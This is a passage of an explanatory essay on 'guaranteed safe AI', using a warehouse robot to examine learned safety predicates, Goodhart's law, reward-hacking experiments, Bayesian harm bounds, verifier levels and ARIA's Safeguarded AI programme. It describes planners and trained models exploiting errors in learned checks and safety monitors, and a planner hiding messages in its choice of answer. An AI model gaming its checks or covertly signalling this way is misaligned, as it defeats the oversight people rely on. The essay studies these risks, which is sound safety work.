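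The warehouse can avoid assuming that the two networks miss independently by testing them as a pair. But by the 3/n rule, it would then need three million independent encounters in which the networks never both miss to support a joint miss rate of one in a million. A single network would need the same number to support that rate.

The shared cause may also lie outside the networks. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier research that traced shared faults to ambiguities and omissions in the common specification. Labelling instructions could have a similar effect on person detectors. If the instructions don't specify whether to mark a driver inside a forklift as a person, both networks may learn to ignore her.

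A laser scanner would probably share fewer errors with the camera network than a second camera network would. It measures distance directly, so a costume or poor lighting that makes the camera network miss a person needn't affect it. But a rack can block both sensors. The engineers can stage encounters behind racks and measure how often both sensors miss the person. They will learn more about shared errors this way than from thousands of encounters in an open aisle.

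## Does the guarantee survive a planner that exploits errors in the learned part?

When engineers stage an encounter behind a rack, they choose the situation the network has to judge. Once the robot has a planner, the planner chooses many of these situations. It compares many possible routes and takes the best one that passes the safety check, so it can select exactly the routes that the check wrongly passes.

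Suppose the warehouse replaces the 3 m rule with a learned predicate, a network that labels each planned route "safe" or "unsafe". A checker has proved that the robot drives only routes that the network labels "safe". That proof stays valid whatever the planner does, but how much safety it provides depends on which of the network's errors the planner finds.

### A thousand tempting routes

The planner has a million routes to choose from, and 1,000 of them are unsafe. The network wrongly accepts each unsafe route with probability 0.1%, independently of the others. If the planner picked a route at random, it would have a one-in-a-million chance of picking one that is both unsafe and accepted. A test on 10,000 random routes would include about ten unsafe ones, and the network would have a 99% chance of rejecting them all.

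Now suppose that the planner picks the fastest route that the network accepts, and that each unsafe route is faster than any safe one because it cuts close past people. The planner will take an unsafe route if the network accepts even one of the 1,000. The chance that the network rejects them all is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The robot therefore has about a 63% chance of driving an unsafe route, although the network is as accurate as before.

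The network doesn't change after training, so whether it accepts one of these routes is settled once for all trips. If it does, a planner with the same options will choose an unsafe route every time.

The chance of at least one wrong acceptance depends on the number of tempting routes as well as the error rate:

| Unsafe routes faster than any safe one | Error rate of 1 in 1,000 | Error rate of 1 in 100,000 |
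|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

Independent errors helped when two networks watched for the same person, but here they increase the risk. If all 1,000 routes ran through the same aisle and the network accepted either all or none of them, the chance of an unsafe trip would be only 0.1%. Real errors are probably partly correlated. Engineers who know nothing about the correlation can only add the probabilities, which gives a useless bound of 1,000 × 0.1% = 100%.

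### Goodhart's law

The general version of this problem is Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Researchers have studied it mostly for reward functions, which give a system a score to maximise. The score is usually a proxy for what the designers want.

Suppose the robot's real value to the warehouse is 2x − y, where x is its speed and y is how closely it passes people, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A network learned to score the robot from recordings in which the fastest drivers also passed closest, so its score is 2x + y. Starting with both at 0, the planner raises x and y in the proportion that increases the score fastest, two parts speed to one part closeness. At full speed, y is 0.5, the score is 2.5 and the real value is 1.5. The planner can then raise the score only by passing closer to people. At y = 1, the score has risen to 3 and the real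 value has fallen to 1.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the law geometrically. The proxy and the real objective point in different directions. If the angle between them is less than 90°, improving the proxy at first improves the real objective too. Once the system reaches a limit on what it can do, it has to move along that limit to keep improving the proxy, and this can make it do worse on the real objective.

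They also measured how often this happens by training systems in small simulated environments, such as grids with up to 14 squares on a side, on proxies that ranged from nearly perfect to unrelated to the real reward. The real reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure depends on the mix of proxies they generated, so it is not an estimate for warehouses, but it shows that the decline is common, though not universal.

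*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if a higher expected proxy score can never mean a lower expected real reward. It proves that this is almost impossible when the system can use any policy (any rule for choosing actions, including rules that involve chance). The only exceptions are trivial cases in which one of the two rewards is constant or both rank all policies identically. The example above suggests why. If a planner can adjust its behaviour slightly in every direction, and the two rewards point in different directions, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other.

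With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist, apart from a degenerate case that later work identified. However, the theorem doesn't help engineers recognise such a proxy, or show that the one they trained is unhackable.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the impossibility result to world models. Unless a model ranks all policies as reality does, or all policies are equally good in the model or in reality, the model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. This remains true if the planner considers only nearly optimal policies. Restricting the planner to a finite list of policies no longer guarantees that such misrankings can be avoided.

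These theorems prove that a misranking exists, but it may be tiny, so the world-model paper also bounds its size. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most 1 in 10,000. If the planner effectively looks ahead 10 steps and the model ranks two policies in the wrong order, the predicted and true differences in total reward can't both exceed about 0.01, out of a possible total of 10. If it looks ahead 100 steps, the limit is about 1 out of 100. Model errors can have a larger effect over longer plans, so a planner with a mediocre model should plan only a short way ahead.

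Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem because a proxy may match the real objective wherever the system usually goes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy in a way that allows unlimited disagreement with the real objective in situations that ordinary behaviour never reaches. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still lead to a policy far worse than the best one, mainly because optimisation changes which situations occur. The paper also proves that a sufficiently low expected error rules this out, but no single error level is low enough for every problem.

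### Experiments with learned scores

Much of the experimental evidence comes from language models. A reward model, a network trained to score answers, often stands in for human judgement. The simplest way to optimise against it is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that picking the highest-scoring answer tests the reward model only at the top of its scale. With 64 answers, the highest-scoring one comes from the top 1% of possible scores about half the time. A flaw confined to that 1% would barely affect the reward model's average accuracy, yet it could determine about half of the system's outputs.

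The effect of increasing N depends on how the errors are distributed. Gui and colleagues prove this for a simple model in which the score is the real quality plus an independent error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a larger N keeps helping. If very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve, an extremely high score eventually carries no information about quality, and the highest-scoring answer is no better than a random one. The result can be worse than random when bad answers have the most variable scores.

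In practice, Gui and colleagues found few declines. They tested 65 combinations of tasks and reward models on public data, and the only failures were in code generation. But the data contained just 32 answers per question, far fewer than the million routes a planner might compare, and they warn against extrapolating beyond the number tested.

In a separate test with 256 answers per problem, one reward model did fail when it was given the answers to mathematics problems without the questions. The share of correct answers peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256. There was no clear decline for any reward model that was also given the questions.

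These results qualify a stronger claim in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), that a broad class of such selection methods inevitably leads to improvement at first and then decline.

A reward model's scores can also be a poor measure of the quality of the answers it selects. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models on 1,000 prompts, using each to pick the best of up to 405 answers per prompt. The standard model gave its chosen answers the highest scores of the three, but a separate "gold" model gave those answers the lowest scores. The gold model was also a neural network, so this is only indirect evidence about what people would prefer.

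Training against a score applies more pressure than selecting from a list. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model learned to satisfy medical rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On questions outside its training set, the proxy score and a more trusted gold score rose together for about 240 training steps. The gold score peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while the proxy climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score dropped 22 points from its peak.

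Learned safety monitors are vulnerable to exploitation too. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that learned monitors worked less well as training penalties than simulated monitors that were less accurate but had uncorrelated errors. A likely reason is that a learned monitor's errors follow patterns that the model can learn to exploit during training.

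### Specifications that can be fully satisfied

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that it should be possible to satisfy a safety specification completely, because a system then has no reason to keep optimizing. Once a route has passed, the robot gains nothing from a higher safety score.

This stops the planner from optimizing the predicate's own score, but the planner in the warehouse was optimizing for speed. The engineers would have to limit that goal as well, for example by asking for any accepted route that delivers the goods within ten minutes. Suppose 100,000 routes meet the deadline, including the 1,000 unsafe ones, and the planner picks at random from those the network accepts. On average the network accepts one unsafe route, so the chance that the planner picks an unsafe route is about 1 in 100,000 instead of 63%.

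That result holds only if the deadline is generous and the choice is unbiased. If only the unsafe routes are fast enough, the chance is 63% again. If exploiting the network's errors were the easiest way to reach a threshold, a planner could do that without looking for a safe route.

### Conservative predicates

The engineers could instead set a stricter threshold for the network to accept a route. If this cut wrong acceptances from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the chance of an unsafe trip would fall from 63% to 1%. The network would also reject more safe routes, so the robot would be slower or sometimes have no route. With a million tempting routes, an unsafe trip would be almost certain even at this threshold.

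A stricter threshold works only if higher scores indicate safer routes. The results of Gui and colleagues on large errors imply that this can fail near the top of the scale, where a route may have a nearly perfect score because the network badly misjudged it.

Karwowski and colleagues tested a cautious method that comes with a proof, and measured how much reward it loses. The method stops optimising when the proxy improves too slowly for the size of the change in behaviour. In the example with speed and closeness, it stops at full speed with y = 0.5, before the real value falls. It prevented the decline in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee also depends on an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the real objective, and no longer holds if the engineers set that limit too low.

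Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss predicates that are sufficient for safety without being necessary. A warehouse version might be "the robot moves only while nobody is in the building". The planner can't find a route that hits a person in an empty building, however many routes it searches. The engineers still have to establish that the building is empty, but door locks and a head count are easier to check than a network's outputs for a million routes. The drawback is that the robot can work only at night.

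### Refusing what any plausible theory predicts is harmful

A system can avoid relying on one predicate by keeping many theories of the world, or many interpretations of the specification, and refusing an action if any plausible one predicts harm.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can fail because the right member may be in the minority. But if the committee acts on the highest estimate of harm from any member, it can't underestimate the danger.

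Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the method uses Bayesian probabilities. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which rises or falls with the evidence to give a posterior probability. Suppose the robot is about to turn a blind corner:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm if it turns now |
|---|---|---|
| People rarely use this aisle | 70% | 0.1% |
| People use it regularly | 25% | 2% |
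| A shift is about to end | 5% | 40% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is about 2.6%. The cautious method ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest chance of harm among those it kept. With α = 0.1, the third theory would need a posterior of at least 10%, so the method drops it and uses 2%. With α = 0.01, the method keeps the third theory and uses 40%.

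The theorem requires α to be less than δ times the true theory's prior. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the real chance of harm never exceeds the system's estimate. Misleading evidence can lower the true theory's posterior, but the probability that it ever falls below δ times the prior is at most δ. If it never does, the posterior stays above α. Since the total in the rule can't exceed 1, the system then always keeps the true theory, and the system's estimate of harm is at least as high as the true theory's.

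If three theories start out equally likely and δ = 5%, α has to be below 0.017. The robot must then use 40% and should wait.

This guarantee suits a planner much better than an average error rate does. It covers all actions at all times simultaneously, and it doesn't require the observations to be independent. If the system has kept the true theory, the planner won't find a route whose danger the system underestimates, however many routes it searches.

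The same approach helps with learned predicates. One theory might define harm as a person being hit, and another as the cameras recording that a person was hit. Both theories fit the evidence equally well while the cameras work. Bengio and colleagues show that, with a small enough α, the system will probably keep both until the recording first fails. Keeping both lets it refuse to tamper with the cameras, provided that the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

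The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list, with a prior above zero. If every theory leaves out forklifts, none of them will predict a collision with one. Nobody knows the true theory's prior, so engineers can't confirm that α is small enough. A longer list is more likely to include the truth, but it usually gives each theory a smaller prior. That requires a smaller α, which lets less plausible theories block an action. For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues also have a simpler bound that doesn't need α, but it holds only after enough data, and they don't calculate how much that is.

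The method was tested on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The machine explodes if a payout is too high, so the levers with the highest payouts are also the most dangerous. There were 1,024 equally likely theories about the payouts, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 games, a very small α prevented most explosions, but the system refused almost every lever and earned little. With α close to 1, the system refused few levers and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values of α, the system performed much like one that averaged the theories.

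The limit on acceptable risk also mattered. Even a system that knew the true theory often exploded when it accepted a 10% risk per turn, because the total risk over 25 such turns is 93%.

A realistic system would have far too many theories to calculate their probabilities exactly, so Bengio and colleagues expect a neural network to estimate them. The theorem doesn't cover that network's errors. One open problem they list is how to ensure that the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. If a planner can search the estimator for mistakes, the warehouse has the same problem as before, with 1,000 tempting routes and an imperfect network.

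### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The estimator might also develop goals of its own and help the planner get past the safety check. To address this risk, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a network on a fixed dataset to predict whether statements are true, and never rewarding it for what happens after someone uses its predictions. A guardrail then uses the network's estimates of harm to withhold dangerous outputs.

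Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose use behind the guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm too far:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

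The proof takes a few lines if we assume C is finite, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. For example, a chatbot might seriously harm 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If each error had a 1% probability and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

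They present this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small only because it assumes the errors are independent. One false belief about what is good for patients could cause all 10,000 errors at once. They acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim.

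The paper defines safety relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, which may not contain enough information to recognise a hazard. The argument also needs a separate assumption that the guardrail would be adequate if the predictor were ideal, because many individually acceptable outputs could add up to a serious risk. The paper excludes errors caused only by too little data or computing power, deliberately misleading queries, and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

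The warehouse planner is such an agent. If the theorem's premises hold, the predictor is unlikely to be steering the robot towards harm, but the planner can still try a million routes and pick one whose danger the predictor has underestimated through ordinary error.

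## Does guaranteed safe AI promise more than a conditional guarantee?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals in which a powerful AI system could take an action only if a verifier can formally show that the action satisfies a safety specification according to a world model. In the warehouse, the planner would propose a route, and the robot could drive it only if the route passed this check.

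Dalrymple and colleagues named this family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI" in 2024. Their definition is more careful than their examples, such as a household robot that never harms anyone and an AI system that stabilises the climate, which sound like promises about the world.

### What the definition requires

A guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from at least one world model, at least one specification and a verifier. It has to meet three criteria:

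1. The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
3. The world model covers every potential future effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, allows for more than can really happen.

The second criterion is a conditional guarantee because it holds only with respect to the model, while the third is a claim about the world. If the model of the warehouse leaves out forklifts, the robot doesn't meet the definition, however good the proof is. The definition therefore requires more than a conditional guarantee, but the verifier can't establish the third criterion, because it checks only the model and can't detect that forklifts are missing. That criterion needs other evidence, and the definition sets no standard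 for how much is enough.

A model can deal with ignorance by allowing for more than can actually happen. Suppose engineers don't know how often someone steps into an aisle as the robot passes, but are sure it happens on at most 2% of passes. The brakes fail at most once in 10,000 stops, whether or not anyone is in the aisle. The chance of a collision caused by brake failure is then at most 2% × 0.01%, or 2 in a million passes. A model that used a single best guess of 0.5% would give 0.5 in a million, which is too low if the true share is 1.5%. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for cases where nobody can give a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle it alongside ordinary probabilities.

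The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. Where neither is available, an estimate of such a limit also meets the definition if it approaches the right value with more computation. After any finite time, that estimate could still be too low by an unknown amount.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to build each part by how much safety it would provide if it succeeded. This is their ranking of world models, with examples from the warehouse:

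| Level | World model | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the code | A driving network trained on past trips |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts the next camera pictures |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested against models that people made | A network that weighs many theories of how people move |
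| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited, whether or not a network helped to write them | A diagram of what makes people enter an aisle, checked by the staff |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Braking equations derived from physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | The code never requests more than 1 m/s, whatever the cameras show |

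The latent world model for the bag of sweets is at level 1, because nobody can read its assumptions.

Level 2 adds a test of whether the network gives enough weight to well-supported models. If traffic engineers have three such models of how crowds move and the network gives all three almost no weight, something is wrong with the network. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a network can give those models plenty of weight and still leave out whatever they leave out.

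Even at level 4, some premises still need support. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a perfect theory of physics wouldn't tell us whether a given molecule is toxic to people. That also depends on facts about human cells, which somebody has to observe.

A system can combine levels, with a strong model of its own machinery and a weaker one of the people around it. A proof about the distance between a robot and a person uses both models, so precise braking equations don't make up for a poor prediction of where the person will walk.

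### Specifications and verifiers

The ranking of specifications has eight levels:

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges rely on their intuitions |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system |
| 3 | Handwritten formulas for limited properties |
| 4 | Logic in which neural networks recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | Formulas built from AI-written parts, all audited by people |
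| 6 | Handwritten formulas for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want, in all contexts |

Neural networks are involved at levels 2, 4 and 5. At level 2, the warehouse's rule might be "keep a safe distance from people", and a language model would decide whether each route complies. There would then be no formula about distances to prove, so a proof could show at most that the robot drives only the routes the language model approves.

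The specification networks for stop signs belong at level 4. At level 5, people can read what the AI system wrote. How much this helps depends on the audit, and even the specialists who reviewed AI-written contracts for C functions often disagreed.

Level 4 ranks above level 3 on the assumption that the specifications succeed. A handwritten rule that the robot never exceeds 1 m/s is at level 3, while a rule that it never endangers anyone, with a network to recognise danger, is at level 4. If the network is right about danger, the second rule protects people from much more. But it's far easier to find out whether a speed limit works than whether a network recognises every danger, so a ranking by how well engineers can support each specification would often put the speed limit higher.

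The verifier levels run from 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to 10. The levels just above 0 use various kinds of testing, followed by fuzzing. From level 6, the search would cover every possible input if it ran forever. At level 8, a formula gives how much the search has covered after a finite time. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be a proof that the probability is zero. Level 10 also requires that people can read and check the proof themselves.

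Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. An estimate that only converges in the long run therefore satisfies their definition but is not a strong guarantee. They consider level 9 enough for formal proofs, because people then have to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code. A neural barrier function that a checker has verified exactly is at level 9.

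The three rankings are separate, so a robot could have a level 9 verifier, a level 1 world model and a level 4 specification. The verifier might prove that, in one network's simulation of the warehouse, the robot never does anything that a second network labels dangerous. The proof would be of nearly the highest grade, but it would depend on two networks that nobody had proved anything about.

### Can a proof reach the physical world?

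Critics of guaranteed safe AI point out that proofs are about symbols. Engineers verified parts of the software that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or that a transistor wouldn't fail on the way down. The critics expect that AI systems in the near future will likewise come with useful proofs about their code, but only rough estimates for everything that happens outside it.

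Defenders of guaranteed safe AI accept that every guarantee is about a model, but they argue that the model can be vague as long as it is sound, meaning that it allows everything the world can do. The warehouse's limit on walking speed already works like this. The drawback of its vagueness is that the robot stops when someone is still 3 m away.

A guarantee is much harder to get for a chatbot that must not manipulate its users, because a sound model would have to include every way a person might react to a message. If the model allows any reaction at all, the verifier will reject every message. If it allows only some reactions, somebody has to show that real people won't react in other ways.

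Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest using a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. This works when the set can be large without making the system useless. A system can allow for every place a person could reach in a second and still be useful, but it may not be useful if it has to allow for everything a person could be talked into.

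Some defenders now concede that the approach suits power grids and supply chains better than chatbots. Critics therefore complain that advocates cite the dangers of very capable AI to show that guarantees are needed, then cite narrow, well-understood domains to show that they are possible. The complaint is partly justified, because the 2024 examples include an AI system that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatment, and a guarantee for that system would need a model of the human body. A verified controller for a power grid would still be worth having, but it would not be evidence that anyone could verify the diagnostic system.

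Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trusted backup controller that can take over. Switching the system off isn't always safe, since a self-driving car in traffic still needs something to steer it. One critic remarked that anyone who had a guarantee wouldn't need a monitor. That would be right about an unconditional guarantee, but the premises of a conditional one can stop being true while the system is running, so it makes sense to monitor them.

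With a backup, the verifier also no longer has to prove that the planner is safe for the whole shift, only that the backup could still stop the robot safely after the planner's next action. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. Since the chance of a model error grows with every step, a guarantee for the next ten minutes is easier to support than one for a year.

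### Two kinds of safe DNA synthesiser

Laboratories use DNA synthesisers to make DNA to order, and someone could misuse one to make a pathogen. Critics and defenders of guaranteed safe AI have argued about whether a synthesiser could be provably safe, partly because "provably safe" can mean two things.

Dalrymple and colleagues list a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens as one of the easier applications. If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, the specification is a string comparison with no learned part. A checker could verify the program that makes the comparison. But a dangerous sequence missing from the list would pass, so the guarantee depends on the list being complete.

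The same paper also describes an AI system that verifies whether the risk of harmful applications of any given sequence stays below a set limit. Verifying this requires a model of how molecules cause disease. Critics object that nobody can simulate a human body in enough detail to predict what a new virus would do to it. Some defenders reply that nobody proposed such a simulation, but this second example comes close to proposing one.

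It is better to use a conservative test. To show that a virus can't infect people, it might be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair would let the virus in. This is far less work than simulating a body. But the test would reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

The conservative test replaces one impossible premise with several that scientists could investigate. The list of surface proteins has to be complete, and the model of how proteins interact must never miss a pair that would let the virus into a cell. A neural network would probably supply that model, so the test would contain a learned predicate, and someone searching for a dangerous sequence would also be searching for the network's errors. The specification also has to cover the right harms, since a virus that destroys crops might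 pass the test.

The dispute is also about probability. Critics consider a synthesiser that makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time hardly worth having, and they take the aim to be near-certainty. Defenders reply that a proven limit on a probability is also a guarantee, which is true under the 2024 definition. But the value of that guarantee depends on who is using the machine. If each attempt to misuse it had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

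### Every safety method makes assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This works for uncertainty the modellers know about. But a model that omits forklifts can't include any uncertainty about them, so the resulting guarantee may look strong despite the omission.

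"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also argues that an AI system would be most dangerous if it could carry out complicated plans reliably. Such a system would need an accurate model of the world, so if it is possible, accurate world models must be possible too. The conclusion follows, but it helps less than it seems to, because the system's model might be spread across billions of weights that nobody can read. Guaranteeing safety also takes more knowledge than causing harm, since a guarantee has to cover every way harm could happen and a dangerous system needs to find only one.

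Proponents of guaranteed safe AI reply, most generally, that any method for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Testing, for example, assumes that the tests resemble the conditions in which the system will be used. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

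Explicit assumptions have practical advantages. A regulator who reads "nobody moves faster than 1.5 m/s" can ask what happens when a worker runs for a closing door. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect public specifications to let outsiders take part in decisions about risk. They expect them to help rival states check each other's compliance too, as inspections have done for nuclear treaties.

When a network writes a level 3 model, which experts can read, this advantage remains in full. With a level 1 simulator, the only explicit assumption is that the simulator is accurate enough. The specific assumptions that could be wrong, such as that people enter an aisle only at its ends, are hidden in the weights, much as they would be in a robot with no world model. A regulator therefore has no list of assumptions to question, although engineers can still usefully test the simulator separately from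 the planner.

A historical comparison has the same limit. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for using models, but the theory of bridges consists of equations engineers can read, with strengths they can measure on steel samples, so the comparison supports levels 3 and 4 far better than level 1.

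### What Gödel's theorem proves

Some advocates go further and argue that formal proof is necessary. They infer from Kurt Gödel's 1929 completeness theorem that if a system is safe, a formal proof of its safety must exist.

The theorem applies to first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". Let T be a list of axioms and φ a statement. If φ is true in every possible world that fits T, then φ can be derived from T. In symbols, where ⊨ means "is true in every world that fits" and ⊢ means "can be derived from",

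if T ⊨ φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The condition covers every world that fits the axioms, and the real world is at most one of them. Suppose T describes the robot, its brakes and its cameras but doesn't limit how fast people move. In the actual warehouse, nobody ever runs and the robot never drives within 1 m of anyone, so the robot is safe. But T also fits a warehouse where someone sprints at the robot and gets too close, so φ isn't true in every world that fits T and can't be proved from T.

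The engineers can add the axiom "nobody moves faster than 1.5 m/s" and obtain a proof, but Gödel's theorem gives them no reason to believe the axiom. They could get an even shorter proof from the false axiom "nobody ever enters the warehouse".

Even an accurate list of axioms, T, may not be enough to prove that a safe system is safe. For example, a robot's computer could search endlessly for a contradiction in T and release the brakes only if it finds one. If T is consistent, the brakes never release. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent T can't prove its own consistency, provided that it includes basic arithmetic and a program could list its axioms. T therefore can't prove that the brakes stay on, even though they do. A larger set of axioms could prove it, but the guarantee would then depend on another premise.

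Nobody would build such a robot. Advocates stress that they want to design systems that people can verify, rather than verify whatever somebody has built. That aim is sensible and doesn't depend on Gödel. His completeness theorem guarantees that whatever follows from the chosen axioms has a proof, however long, but it doesn't help anyone choose axioms that are true of the warehouse.

### Leaving the AI system nothing to choose

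Another idea from the defenders is to limit the choices of an AI system that might be working against its users. A planner with many acceptable answers can use its choice among them to exploit errors in the check or to pass on a hidden message. If it can choose among 1,023 acceptable routes or decline to answer, it has 1,024 options, and its choice can carry 10 bits of information. If the verifier also proves that only one route satisfies the specification, the planner can only give that route or decline, so its choice can carry only one bit.

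This use of proof is attractive because it works whatever the planner's motives are. But the specification has to single out one answer, such as the fastest safe route with a rule for ties. If a network decides which routes are safe, that answer is the fastest route the network accepts. In the earlier example with 1,000 tempting routes, that route had a 63% chance of being unsafe, and even an honest planner would have to return it.

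### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds ambitious research. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI systems. ARIA wanted AI to have quantitative safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

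The programme had three parts. The first would develop a formal language for world models and a platform to check proofs. The second would use advanced AI to help experts write the models and to train the systems under the gatekeeper's control. The third would use a gatekeeper in a critical physical operation. The programme's original thesis, from early 2024, also had a political aim, according to Ammann in the second version, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). The aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers of this kind.

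In November 2025 the programme cancelled the main funding round for its machine-learning part, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then its director, explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected, so he thought many of the abilities the programme wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway. He had already concluded that the round would more likely than not end without a winner. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the software tools.

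Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals over dedicated wires, but many now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. A programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, had set a precedent. Ammann reports that verified software from that programme, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real machines, one of them a helicopter with people on board.

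Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, had become the programme's director by the time of the second thesis. She adds that the programme also changed because international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, in the hope of moving on to systems that combine software with physical processes, such as energy networks and medical devices. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

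*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project from ARIA's 2026 call for proposals. Its researchers want to build software for running language models, with machine-checked proofs that the software works correctly. One serious failure would be a leak between two customers whose queries share a processor. A proof against such leaks would be valuable, but it wouldn't cover what the model tells either customer.

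According to the call, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is true of proofs, but generally not of specifications that an AI system wrote. Ammann is more cautious and lists as an open question how far the programme's benefits from AI will depend on whether the AI systems are reliable and share their users' aims.

ARIA's stated reasons are faster AI progress and a less favourable political outlook. These aren't an admission that physical world models don't work, and Ammann still wants models of physical systems. But the programme's first demonstrations will be in the area where the fewest premises concern people or physics. A firewall receives bytes, and its designers can define exactly which ones it should block. If the firewall succeeds, it will show that AI can make verified software much cheaper, but it will provide little evidence about whether anyone can write a sound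 model of a busy warehouse.

The narrower aim has support outside the programme. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that proving only the properties people can define formally would still remove many of the ways an AI agent could exploit a system.

### Has the problem only been moved?

Critics often object that a proof only moves the safety problem from the AI system to the specification and the world model. Ammann describes the effect similarly. As proofs become easier to produce, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people need to audit these carefully. Part of the programme's money therefore goes to tools that look for hidden assumptions and show reviewers surprising cases that a specification allows.

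She also accepts the critics' point that a regulator who receives a proof from another organisation needs a reason to think it applies to the machine in front of them. Digital signatures can tie a proof to a particular program, but somebody still has to make sure that the machine runs that program on unaltered hardware. This is the Code premise from the warehouse example, and both sides agree that it needs its own evidence.

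Ammann suggests that for climate models and similar science, we may need to verify consistency instead of correctness. In 1985, Brian Cantwell Smith proposed nearly the same change of vocabulary for all program proofs.

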